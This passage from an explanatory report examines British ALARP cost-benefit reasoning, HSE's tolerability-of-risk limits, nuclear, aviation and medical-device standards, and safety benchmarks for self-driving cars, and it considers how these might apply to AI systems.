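where C is the cost of the measure, B is the money value of the harm it can be expected to avert, and D is the disproportion factor, the number of times by which cost may exceed benefit before the excess becomes gross. B is the reduction in the yearly chance of an accident, multiplied by the number of years the measure will last and by the value of the harm the accident would do.

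Calculating B requires a monetary value for preventing a death. The value of preventing a fatality is the rate used to value small reductions in risk across many people, not the worth of any particular person. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives £2,264,000 for each fatal injury at 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost, a monetary estimate of the loss of life itself, and the other £570,000 covers financial costs such as lost output, medical treatment and legal work. If 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, we can expect one of them to die, and removing that risk would be worth about £17 per person, counting only the human cost.

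HSE also divides the £2,264,000 according to who bears it. About £2,012,000 falls on the individual, £140,900 on the government and £111,200 on the employer. ALARP requires a company to count the whole cost of a death at work, not just the roughly 5 per cent that it bears itself.

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE guidance, works through a cost-benefit analysis for a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The estimated chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 4,000 over the plant's 25-year lifetime. The draft uses 2003 values.

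| Harm | People | Value per person | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,250,000 | £6,250 |
| Major injury | 40 | £140,000 | £1,400 |
| Minor injury | 200 | £11,000 | £550 |
| Total | | | £8,200 |

The arithmetic is correct. The first line, for example, is 20 × £1,250,000 × 1/100,000 × 25. The benefit of removing the danger is £8,200, and since a disproportion factor above 10 is unlikely, the company might have to spend up to about £82,000. It would have to justify using a smaller factor. Using today's value for a death would raise the first line to £11,320.

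£82,000 may seem very little to spend when 20 lives are at stake because it reflects only a 1 in 4,000 chance of an explosion. An explosion would cause £32.8 million of harm on the same values. HSE gives its staff the example of spending £1 million to prevent a major explosion capable of killing 150 people, which is obviously proportionate if the explosion would otherwise be at all likely. At the chemical plant's odds, with today's value for a death and a factor of 10, a company would have to spend at most about £849,000 to prevent 150 deaths, which is less than HSE's £1 million.

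The limit therefore depends heavily on the estimated frequency, which is partly guesswork for a rare explosion. The UKOPA draft warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Suppose the plant's managers reject a £150,000 safety system because the limit is £82,000. If explosions are three times as frequent as they think, the limit is £246,000 and they should have bought it. A cost that exceeds the limit by less than the margin of error is not a compelling reason to refuse, unless the managers have already used the most pessimistic figures.

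The rules on costs also favour safety. A company may count the cost of installing and running a measure, including training, maintenance and any shutdown needed solely to fit it. It must subtract any savings, and it cannot use the price of a needlessly expensive version. If an oil platform stops production for the work, the operator cannot count the oil left in the ground as a loss, because it can extract that oil later.

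Discounting also favours the safer option. The UKOPA draft discounts future costs by at least 3.5 per cent a year but future safety benefits by no more than 1.5 per cent. At those rates, £1 of cost 25 years from now counts as 42p today, while £1 of safety benefit counts as 69p. HSE explains the gap by assuming that people value safety more as they become richer.

### How much is grossly disproportionate?

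According to HSE, the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and the regulator has no formula of its own, so inspectors have to judge each case. Their rules of thumb for the disproportion factor go back to the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where HSE proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it proposed 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high.

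UKOPA recommends a factor of 10 to pipeline companies that have not chosen their own. The withdrawn HSE guidance for chemical sites set a minimum of 1, because a lower factor would be biased against safety, and mentioned a suggested maximum of 10. According to the guidance, nobody was sure how the factor should rise between those values.

With a disproportion factor of 2, a company would have to spend up to about £4.5 million to prevent one expected death, and with a factor of 10, up to about £22.6 million. One could object that if £2.26 million is already the full value of preventing a death, spending ten times as much wastes money that could save more people elsewhere.

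One reply is that a company that saves £20 million on safety will not normally give it to a hospital. Another is that the company estimates the benefits itself and has an interest in finding them small, so a large factor leaves room for error and optimism. The second reply is fairly persuasive for rare disasters, where the numbers are very uncertain, but weaker for familiar accidents with good statistics. This suggests that the factor should depend on the quality of the evidence as well as the size of the risk.

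### The European Commission's challenge

A 1989 European directive on safety at work obliges employers to keep their workers safe and healthy in everything connected with the job, and does not mention what is reasonably practicable. British law limits the employer's duty to what is reasonably practicable, and the European Commission thought this let employers avoid liability too easily. In 2005 it took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice over the limit, in case C-127/05.

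In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the Commission accepted before the European Court of Justice that no employer could remove every danger. But it argued that employers should remain responsible whenever work harmed someone, except in unusual or exceptional circumstances that no amount of care could have overcome. It pointed out that negotiators had rejected a British and Irish request to put "reasonably practicable" into the directive. A recital in the directive also states that safety at work should not be subordinate to "purely economic considerations", and the British test takes cost into account.

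The United Kingdom replied that the directive set employers' duties but left each country to decide who should be liable after an accident. British employers were automatically guilty of a crime unless they could prove a narrow defence, and courts ignored the employer's wealth. Criminal penalties might also deter employers more than damages would, because employers could insure against damages. Britain had long had one of the lowest numbers of workplace accidents in Europe.

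The Court dismissed the case in June 2007. It found nothing in the directive that made employers liable without fault. The rejected request did not support the Commission's case either, because the two delegations had wanted the words out of concern that common-law courts, which have to read statutes literally, might enforce an absolute duty to the letter.

The remaining question was how much an employer has to do before any accident happens. The Commission had agreed that the duty did not mean zero risk, and that an employer might reasonably find some risks too small to need any precautions. These concessions weakened its case, because it had not explained what the duty did require and so could not show that the British version required less. The Commission therefore failed to meet its burden of proof.

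The judges held that the Commission had not proved its complaint. They did not examine the test of gross disproportion and approve it. The European trade unions' research institute, ETUI-REHS, still read the ruling as accepting that financial considerations can limit the employer's duty, in *ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers’ health and safety* (2007). Angus Stewart complained of the judgment's "more than usually Delphic obscurity" in *The Oracle has spoken* (2007), an article for Scottish lawyers. ALARP survived a challenge under EU law, but the case is weak evidence that cost is a legitimate reason to leave workers in danger.

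### Medical devices: as far as possible

Unlike ALARP, the EU's test for reducing the risks of medical devices does not include the manufacturer's expense. Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation (2017) requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which it defines as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio. The remaining risks must also be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. In their 2012 edition of ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, European standards bodies noted that ALARP contains an economic element, which the device directives of the time did not allow.

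The maker of the software that reads mammograms could reduce the number of missed tumours by having a second, independent program check every scan. Under ALARP, the maker could refuse if the cost of the second program were grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent, but cost alone would not justify refusing under the device rules. The maker could also avoid missing tumours by flagging every scan as suspicious, but this would make the software useless and send many healthy women for biopsies. The device rules exclude this measure because it would worsen the balance of benefit and risk.

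Taken literally, the device standard has no obvious stopping point, since a manufacturer can nearly always run one more test. But the regulation also refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art, which partly reflects what manufacturers can afford. The two standards may therefore lead to similar precautions more often than their wording suggests.

The device rules suit AI better than ALARP in one respect, because they count the benefit that users lose to a safety measure. The ALARP calculation could leave that loss out. Under the UKOPA draft, a company may count only its own costs against a safety measure, not costs that fall on the public. This makes sense for a chemical plant, where the public's main interest is in preventing accidents. But when a developer makes a chatbot more cautious, much of the loss falls on users who no longer get a useful answer. Using the device rules requires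 measuring the benefit, however, which is easier for software that only reads mammograms than for a chatbot with thousands of uses.

### ALARP and AI at work

HSE already applies ALARP to AI. In its current policy statement, HSE explains that the 1974 Act covers any technology because it sets goals without prescribing how to achieve them. Employers must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety at work and reduce the risk, including the risk of cyberattack, so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE plans to publish new guidance on this in 2026/27. It hopes that as benchmarks develop, AI will stop being a novel risk and employers will manage it like any other.

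Employers already use AI for a wide range of work. Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* describes an HSE study of about 250 cases, including systems that predict equipment failures, write training material, control vehicles and monitor workers. The policy covers workplaces and products for use at work, so it has little relevance to someone at home asking a chatbot about a medicine.

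The usual starting point, recognised good practice, is largely missing for general-purpose AI. For new technology, HSE's procedure is to follow whatever good practice exists, then compare the risk with the sacrifice from first principles. This moves most of the work to the comparison, which is the hardest stage. The rule about unusually careful companies could also cause trouble, because if one leading developer adopts a valuable safeguard, the others need not follow until the regulator has recognised it. That is sensible for ladders, which change slowly, but leading AI companies may release several new models while a regulator is still consulting about the last one.

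ALARP also requires a list of possible measures and a fair idea of what each would achieve. In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (2025), Colin Chambers, an HSE scientist giving his own views, tried to produce such a list for a driverless factory vehicle. He adapted several standard engineering methods to look for problems such as overconfidence, misleading training data and "drift", in which performance worsens as conditions change.

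One of these methods estimates how often an accident will get past several layers of protection. In an illustrative case, the vehicle makes a dangerous navigation error once every ten years. Anomaly-detection software fails to stop the error one time in ten, as does a human operator with a remote override. A separate laser-based collision-avoidance system fails one time in a hundred, and an emergency stop button one time in ten. Multiplying the error rate by these four failure rates gives one collision every million years, a tenth of the target rate of one every 100,000 years.

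The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Chambers warns that the anomaly detector may share the vehicle's blind spots if both learned from similar data. If the detector always fails when the vehicle does, the estimate becomes one collision in 100,000 years, which only just meets the target. If the human operator is also too tired or slow to help, the estimate becomes one in 10,000 years, which misses the target by a factor of ten.

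Chambers concludes that engineers can adapt the traditional methods to simple AI systems, but that even regular reassessment may miss risks that change over time. A chatbot is much harder to analyse than a factory vehicle. Its developer may know that a new filter blocks 90 per cent of the harmful requests in a test, but the test does not show how many injuries the filter will prevent among real users, which the formula requires.

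When nobody can estimate a measure's benefit well enough, UKOPA tells pipeline operators to apply the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is not a sufficient reason to do nothing. This works if few measures have uncertain benefits, but an AI developer might face hundreds of them, from extra months of testing to withholding the model altogether. ALARP lets a company reject a measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, but the company cannot show this without an estimate of the benefit. It would have to adopt every measure or choose among them on other grounds.

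A duty-holder may also lack the evidence to show that it has done enough. HSE describes the duty-holder as the person or organisation that creates the risk. If a hospital uses a chatbot to summarise patients' notes, the hospital is an obvious candidate. It can train its staff and check a sample of the summaries, but it normally cannot examine the training data or repeat the developer's safety tests, and the developer may change the model without asking. In a prosecution, the hospital would have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, even though another company would hold much of the relevant information.

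Section 6 of the 1974 Act requires anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work to carry out the testing needed to make sure it is safe. In an answer on AI reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a minister confirmed that the supplier has to devise those tests. It is less clear whether a chatbot counts as an article, since the Act defines one in terms of machinery, equipment and appliances.

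Even if it does, the developer also lacks information. It knows how it built and tested the model, but it may never learn that a nurse acted on a faulty summary or that a patient was harmed. Harold Walker, in defending section 40, assumed that the defendant had already studied the danger and the possible precautions. The Coal Board could send someone to look at the roadway, but the hospital and the developer would each need the other's records before either could weigh the risk against the sacrifice.

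## The tolerability of risk framework and its numerical limits

Under ALARP, a company may stop adding precautions once the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, even if the plant is still very dangerous. The tolerability of risk framework, which grew out of a public inquiry into a nuclear power station, adds an upper limit on the risk itself.

### From Sizewell B to every workplace

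Sir Frank Layfield led the inquiry into plans for the Sizewell B reactor in Suffolk. In his 1986 report, he complained that the public had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear safety regulation. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public, so that experts, Parliament and ordinary people could comment on them.

HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which a government spokesman described to the House of Lords as a contribution to public discussion (Hansard, 1988). Many experts had thought the subject too difficult for most people, or feared that discussing it publicly would only provoke objections. HSE replied that experts alone should not decide whether a risk is tolerable, since other people have to bear it.

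Michael Barnes examined the document at a later inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset, and HSE revised it in 1992 in light of his conclusions. By then HSE was using the same approach for other major industrial hazards. In 2001, *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended the approach to all the risks HSE regulates. HSE received more than 150 responses to the draft and reports that none identified an area where the criteria would cause difficulties.

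### The three regions

HSE draws the framework as a triangle, with risk increasing from the bottom to the top.

The top of the triangle is the unacceptable region, where HSE would rule out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue it. Emergency crews, for example, may briefly face this level of risk to save lives.

The tolerable region is in the middle. People put up with these risks in return for benefits such as jobs, cheaper goods or a reliable electricity supply, on the understanding that the operator has assessed the risk using the best available evidence, has reduced it as far as ALARP requires, and will review it periodically. HSE uses "accept" to mean taking a risk "pretty well as it is", whereas people still want to see a tolerable risk reduced.

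The broadly acceptable region at the bottom contains risks that most people would regard as trivial in daily life. The regulator doesn't usually ask for more precautions here, although the employer must still take any that are reasonably practicable.

In the lower two regions, HSE mostly weighs costs against benefits. In the top region, it applies a principle of equity, under which nobody should have to bear more than a certain risk for the good of others. Suppose a power station supplied a million homes but killed one of its 100 workers every year. The electricity might well be worth more than the monetary value usually placed on one life, but the station would still be unacceptable.

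### Where the individual limits came from

All of the limits for individuals are yearly chances of death.

| Limit | What it applies to | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that workers should face | The highest risk that large groups of British workers already bore |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a member of the public should face from a large industrial plant | A tenth of the workers' limit |
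| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear power station | Barnes's conclusion at Hinkley Point |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Top of the broadly acceptable region | Everyday risks that people ignore, such as electrocution at home |

HSE took the limit for workers from accident statistics. A risk of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, faced more. The limit therefore describes what workers had put up with, which is not quite a reason why they should. If mining had been twice as deadly in the 1980s, the same method might have produced a higher limit.

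The figure of 1 in 1,000 also fits the rules on radiation. HSE put the risk of fatal cancer at 5 in 100,000 for each millisievert, a unit of radiation dose. New guidance would in effect limit workers to 20 millisieverts a year, which gives a risk of 20 × 5/100,000, or 1 in 1,000. The match is less exact than it looks, because a radiation death usually comes late in life and shortens it by about 15 years, compared with 35 for a typical fatal accident.

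HSE set the public's limit at a tenth of the workers' limit but did not really derive the factor of ten. It noted that the resulting limit happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. That comparison offers limited reassurance, because motorists benefit from driving and have some control over the danger, while the neighbours of a chemical plant may have neither benefit nor control. HSE itself warned that equal risks from different hazards do not mean the same thing to everyone.

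Barnes had wanted a stricter limit for the public of 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted this as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, which could achieve it, but refused to impose it on every industrial plant. It also declined to adopt, as a regulatory benchmark, his proposed limit of 1 in 5,000 for the average worker at a plant. The average would depend on whom the company counted, so including office staff who never went near the radiation would make the plant look safer.

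The lowest figure, 1 in a million, rests on a comparison with the other dangers of life. HSE puts a person's annual chance of dying, averaged over a lifetime, at about 1 in 100, so an extra 1 in a million increases it by one part in 10,000. Many activities that carry this level of risk also save lives. Electricity kills a few people every year, but it also runs life-support machines and heats homes.

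HSE uses lower figures when it advises local authorities on building near hazardous plants. It generally opposes new housing where the yearly risk to a resident would be above 10 in a million, a tenth of what it would tolerate for people already living near a plant. This is partly because refusing planning permission is much cheaper than making an existing plant safer.

### Accidents that kill many people

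Limits on individual risk do not reflect how many people one accident could kill, so regulators also set limits on societal risk. In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested an early limit of this kind, which related the acceptable frequency of a reactor accident to the amount of radioactive iodine it released.

The usual tool today is the F-N curve, which shows the frequency, F, of accidents that would kill at least N people. Suppose a chemical site could have three kinds of accident: one that kills 5 people, with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000; one that kills 50, with a chance of 1 in 10,000; and one that kills 200, with a chance of 1 in 100,000. The frequency of accidents that kill at least 5 people is the sum of all three chances, or about 1 in 900 a year.

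| Deaths (N) | Yearly chance of an accident killing at least N people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 1 in 900 | 1 in 500 |
| 50 | About 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 200 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The 2001 document provides only one point on the limit line. HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The other limits in the table come from a line that HSE drew through this point in its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, explain. The line has a slope of −1 on a logarithmic graph, which means that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. In symbols, the limit is

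F = 1/(100 × N)

A second line, a hundred times lower, marks the top of the broadly acceptable region. The chemical site falls between the two lines, so its risk is tolerable if the operator has satisfied ALARP.

The 1 in 5,000 figure comes from Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where people lived close to large industrial installations. HSE studied the danger there and, after the operators made improvements, calculated that the chance of an accident that could cause more than 1,500 casualties was about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE also considered the Thames Barrier, whose designers had to keep the chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year.

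The choice of 50 deaths is harder to explain. In its 1992 document, HSE described the Canvey limit as 500 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. Nine years later it gave the same frequency for 50 deaths, again citing Canvey, without explaining the difference. On a line with a slope of −1, the later version is ten times stricter. The number is therefore less well supported than its wide use in industry would suggest, though it errs on the side of safety.

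A regulator can allow for the public's greater aversion to large accidents by making the line steeper. With a slope of −2, an accident killing 500 people would have to be 100 times rarer than one killing 50, so its limit would be 1 in 500,000 a year. The committee that devised the Canvey line chose not to add this weighting, but in 1980 American advisers on reactor safety proposed an aversion coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. If we apply it as an exponent, an accident that kills 100 people counts as 100^1.2, or about 251 deaths.

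It is reasonable to worry more about large accidents because they can force evacuations, ruin land and damage trust in public institutions. HSE hoped to combine these losses into a single measure called "total detriment", but there was no agreed way to value them. An aversion coefficient is a crude substitute, because it treats each death as worse when more people die in the same accident. It may also draw money away from preventing common accidents, which could kill more people overall.

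### One failure in a billion flight hours

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours applies to failures of aircraft systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the figure to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s.

British officials began with the accident record of the time, which was roughly one severe accident in every million hours of flight. They estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused about 10 per cent of these accidents, so that system failures together should cause no more than one in ten million hours. Checking that every hazard on an aircraft added up to less than this was impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

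1/1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The limit of one failure per billion hours for each failure condition depends on a rough historical rate, a rough percentage and a convenient round number. An aircraft with 200 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a catastrophic failure every five million hours on average, twice as often as the British intended.

Engineers have other safeguards against this weakness. A design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A manufacturer also cannot rely on the calculation if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The FAA says its figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them since the 1970s because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, and that record supports the figures better than the original calculation does.

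### The American 0.1 per cent rule

American nuclear regulators set their limit as a fraction of other risks. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain its safety objectives more clearly. The NRC published its final goals in 1986. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the long argument over them.

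The commissioners first said that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life and should be no more dangerous to society than other practical ways of generating electricity. They then defined "no significant risk" numerically. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes.

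If accidents kill 1 American in 2,000 each year, the rule allows a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000,000 from a reactor accident. The cancer limit is looser in absolute terms because cancer is so common. At the yearly cancer risk of 1 in 300 that HSE gave for Britain, the limit would be 1 in 300,000.

The commissioners thought that at the 0.1 per cent level nobody would have any special reason to worry about living near a plant. They did not claim that a higher risk would necessarily be significant, and many people in the industry had argued for 1 per cent. Because the limit is a percentage of the risk from other accidents, the permitted risk from reactors rises when more Americans die on the roads, even if the reactors have not changed.

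An average depends on the area it covers. For prompt deaths, the NRC counts people within a mile of the site boundary, who would be in the most danger. For cancer, it first proposed a radius of 50 miles, but that would have lowered the average by including many people who would receive little radiation. The final policy uses ten miles.

Neither number limits the total harm to society. The NRC's advisers pointed out that the cancer goal is really a limit on individual risk, because it doesn't depend on how many people live nearby. In 1980 they had proposed a limit on total deaths, based partly on a comparison with coal. They estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours it generated, and suggested a maximum of 10 delayed cancer deaths for a nuclear plant producing the same amount of electricity.

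The NRC uses the goals mainly to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough. It does not make them conditions for a licence, because it decided in 1990 that estimates of risk were still too uncertain for that. For practical work it added simpler measures, such as a chance of serious damage to the reactor core of less than 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate this more reliably than eventual deaths, much as AI companies find it easier to test a model's capabilities than to estimate the harm it will do.

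### Limits mistaken for targets

HSE explains in its nuclear document that the law requires employers to do better than a level that is only just tolerable, so meeting a numerical limit is not enough. HSE also says that the limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was 1 in 12,984 in farming and forestry and 1 in 21,438 in construction, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Most of the pressure to improve safety in these industries came from ALARP and good practice.

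Stanley and colleagues, who are safety consultants, complain that chemical companies set their own targets for particular accidents, often by borrowing HSE's limits without understanding them. HSE's limit for individual risk covers all the hazards a person faces, so a company that applies it separately to ten hazards, each with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, could expose one worker to a total yearly risk of about 1 in 100.

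The opposite mistake can lead a company to install an expensive safety system it doesn't need. Suppose an accident that happens once in 1,000 years would kill whichever of five operators was on duty. If they share the shifts equally, each has a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000. Comparing the frequency of the accident with the limit for an individual overstates each operator's risk by a factor of five.

Stanley and colleagues still want companies to set numerical targets, but to choose the right kind of risk first and then work out how much of the total each accident may account for. This is sensible for chemical plants, where the rules for doing so are well established. But if specialists often make such mistakes with familiar hazards, they would probably make more in a field with no settled method.

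US radiation rules have long combined dose limits with a duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which is similar to ALARP. In an executive order in May 2025, President Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider this duty and questioned the linear no-threshold model, under which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and no dose is completely safe.

The Department of Energy has since removed ALARA from its own regulations, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). On 1 July 2026 the NRC also proposed replacing the ALARA requirement, while keeping its existing dose limits (NRC, 2026). The proposal describes a possible move to a system that relies mainly on fixed limits. Officials expected to issue final rules in November 2026.

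Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) points out that the dose limits are themselves based on the linear model. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* makes the related criticism that the NRC confirmed the basic science behind the model while proposing to drop the duty that follows from it.

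The critics seem to be right about the logic, whatever the old rules cost. Suppose cheap shielding would cut a worker's yearly dose from 20 millisieverts to 2. On HSE's 1992 figures, this would reduce the risk of fatal cancer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. An employer who only has to meet a fixed limit of 20 millisieverts could leave the shielding out. The NRC's supporters can reply that ALARA sometimes leads companies to spend large sums on tiny reductions in dose, but a test of reasonable cost is already supposed to prevent that.

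### What the numbers depend on

A numerical limit needs a clear boundary around the activity. HSE's criterion for 50 deaths applies to a single major industrial activity, such as all the chemical units one company controls on a site, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. For general-purpose AI, it is unclear whether the activity is the model, each product built on it or each business that uses it. If 1,000 businesses use the same model and each one just meets the limit, the model may cause 1,000 times the harm that the limit appears to allow.

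Regulators also need to know who is exposed. The people within a mile of a reactor are few and fairly easy to count. A chatbot with a billion users could meet HSE's strictest individual limit, a yearly risk of 1 in a million, and still kill 1,000 people a year. An F-N curve would not show these deaths as a disaster, because they would happen separately. HSE recognises that the total across a population may be unacceptable even when each person's risk is low, but it has no general numerical limit for that total.

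The estimates require a model of how a system fails. Nuclear engineers combine the known failure rates of pumps and valves with allowances for human error, but some mistakes are still hard to quantify. In 1992 HSE judged that good design could keep such mistakes from raising the chance of a large radiation release as much as tenfold. No one can yet put a comparable bound on the unknown failures of a general-purpose AI system.

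Regulators sometimes regulate without a probability when they cannot calculate one. The FAA exempts evacuation equipment from its numerical analysis because too many factors affect how an evacuation unfolds, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. For many hazardous chemicals, HSE cannot say how likely a given exposure is to harm workers, so it limits the amount in the air they breathe. These precedents are probably more useful for AI than the figure of 1 in a million, because they do not require anyone to invent a failure rate.

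Finally, somebody other than the operator must be able to check the estimate and act on it. British nuclear inspectors could examine a power station's safety calculations and refuse to let a reactor restart after its periodic shutdown. HSE invited public comments on its limits in 1988 and 1999, and Barnes examined them at the Hinkley Point inquiry. An AI company could copy HSE's numbers into its own policy, but the company itself would choose the limit, estimate the risk and decide whether it had passed.

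## No worse than what it replaces: accident rates for self-driving cars

Anyone who sets a numerical limit on risk has to defend the number. A relative standard avoids some of this difficulty by comparing a new system with the one it replaces. Societies already put up with the accidents that human drivers cause, so a driverless car that causes no more of them should arguably be acceptable too.

French railway engineers call this idea GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". A European railway standard, EN 50126, described it alongside ALARP as a way to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Under GAMAB, a new rail system may carry no more risk overall than an equivalent existing one. If a city replaces an old metro line with driverless trains, the automatic doors may injure more passengers than the old doors did, as long as the new line reduces other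 risks by at least as much, perhaps because no driver can pass a red signal.

Each improvement also raises the standard for the next system, since the driverless line's successor has to be at least as safe. But GAMAB uses the old line's accidents as the baseline, even if there were always too many. Somebody also has to decide which existing system counts as equivalent. A driverless taxi looks very safe if it replaces a drunk driver's trip home, but much less safe if it replaces a train journey.

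### Which human driver?

Germany's transport minister set up a commission in 2016 to write ethical rules for driverless cars. Its 14 members included Eric Hilgendorf, the criminal lawyer who has applied permitted risk to such cars, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) concluded that the state may license automated cars only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers, which it called "a positive balance of risks". It said that if the balance is positive, accidents that no technology can prevent are not a reason to keep the cars off the road.

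A positive balance doesn't excuse carelessness. The commission compared automated cars to airbags, which occasionally kill someone by inflating at the wrong moment. As under permitted risk, the manufacturer avoids liability for such a death only if it took all reasonable precautions. A company whose cars halved road deaths would still have to repair a known fault.

The commission did not specify which human drivers it meant, and the choice makes a large difference. Suppose drunk or distracted drivers do 10 per cent of the driving in a city but cause 40 per cent of the crashes. The remaining drivers do 90 per cent of the driving and cause 60 per cent of the crashes, so their crash rate is two-thirds of the average. A driverless car that crashes 20 per cent less often than the average driver would still crash more often than these sober, attentive drivers, who do most of the driving.

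British law compares automated vehicles with better-than-average drivers. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to write principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government published draft principles in June 2026. The accompanying consultation document, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), explains that careful and competent drivers are safer than average because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted, or capable of driving well but careless. The Act also requires the principles to aim for safer British roads overall.

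Ministers considered asking for a higher standard than this but decided against it because nobody could define or measure one, and because it would go beyond a planned United Nations regulation and probably delay the cars.

Even the standard they chose is hard to measure, because no one records how many miles careful people drive. The draft therefore describes behaviour: controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing well with other road users and adapting to conditions. Officials have already adapted the framework that British driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, in which the benchmark is a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

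One advantage of judging behaviour is that an examiner can do it before a car has driven millions of miles. But the Department for Transport assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers will crash as rarely. We can make that inference about people because those who drive well for 40 minutes tend to fail in familiar ways afterwards. A machine might pass the same test and still misread a row of traffic cones that any learner would understand.

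### A number in a European footnote

The European Union suggests a numerical criterion but does not require it. Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, a manufacturer must show that its vehicles are free of unreasonable risk "when compared with comparable transport services". The manufacturer proposes its own acceptance criteria, using available information on accidents, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the art. A footnote gives the suggested criterion of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU.

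At an average speed of 30 miles an hour, this rate would be one death per 300 million miles. The American rate, 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, is about three times as high.

The regulation also allows other measures. Guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) mentions injury rates, collision rates and the energy of impacts, as long as the manufacturer can show that its vehicles do not make comparable services less safe. The JRC also acknowledges that the figure in the footnote does not account for how well careful people drive, so it is closer to the average driver than to the British standard. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026, mainly for cars that park themselves, but did not change the figure.

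### How many miles without a death?

To test whether driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, we can calculate how far a fleet would have to drive without a death before luck became an unlikely explanation.

Call the human death rate r. If a fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, we expect r × m deaths in m miles. When deaths are rare and independent of one another, the chance of having none at all is

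e^(−r × m)

For 95 per cent confidence, this chance has to be no more than 5 per cent. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for m gives

m = ln(20)/r ≈ 3.0/r

At the American rate, a fleet would have to drive about 272 million miles without killing anyone. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have only a 1 in 20 chance of doing so. On the European criterion, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death. EU rules generally limit registrations of a driverless vehicle type to 1,500 a year, and 1,500 vehicles running for 12 hours a day would take more than four and a half years to reach that total.

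A single death makes the test longer, even if the driverless car was not at fault.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below the human one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

Cars that are safer than human drivers can easily fail a test that requires 272 million miles without a death. A fleet 20 per cent safer would have only a 9 per cent chance of passing, and one 80 per cent safer would still fail almost half the time. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence about the cars' safety. And if a regulator required the test before allowing any driverless service, the cars could never drive enough miles to complete it.

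The calculation also assumes that the death rate stays the same, but companies change the software often and move into new cities. It is debatable how many of the old miles should count for the new version.

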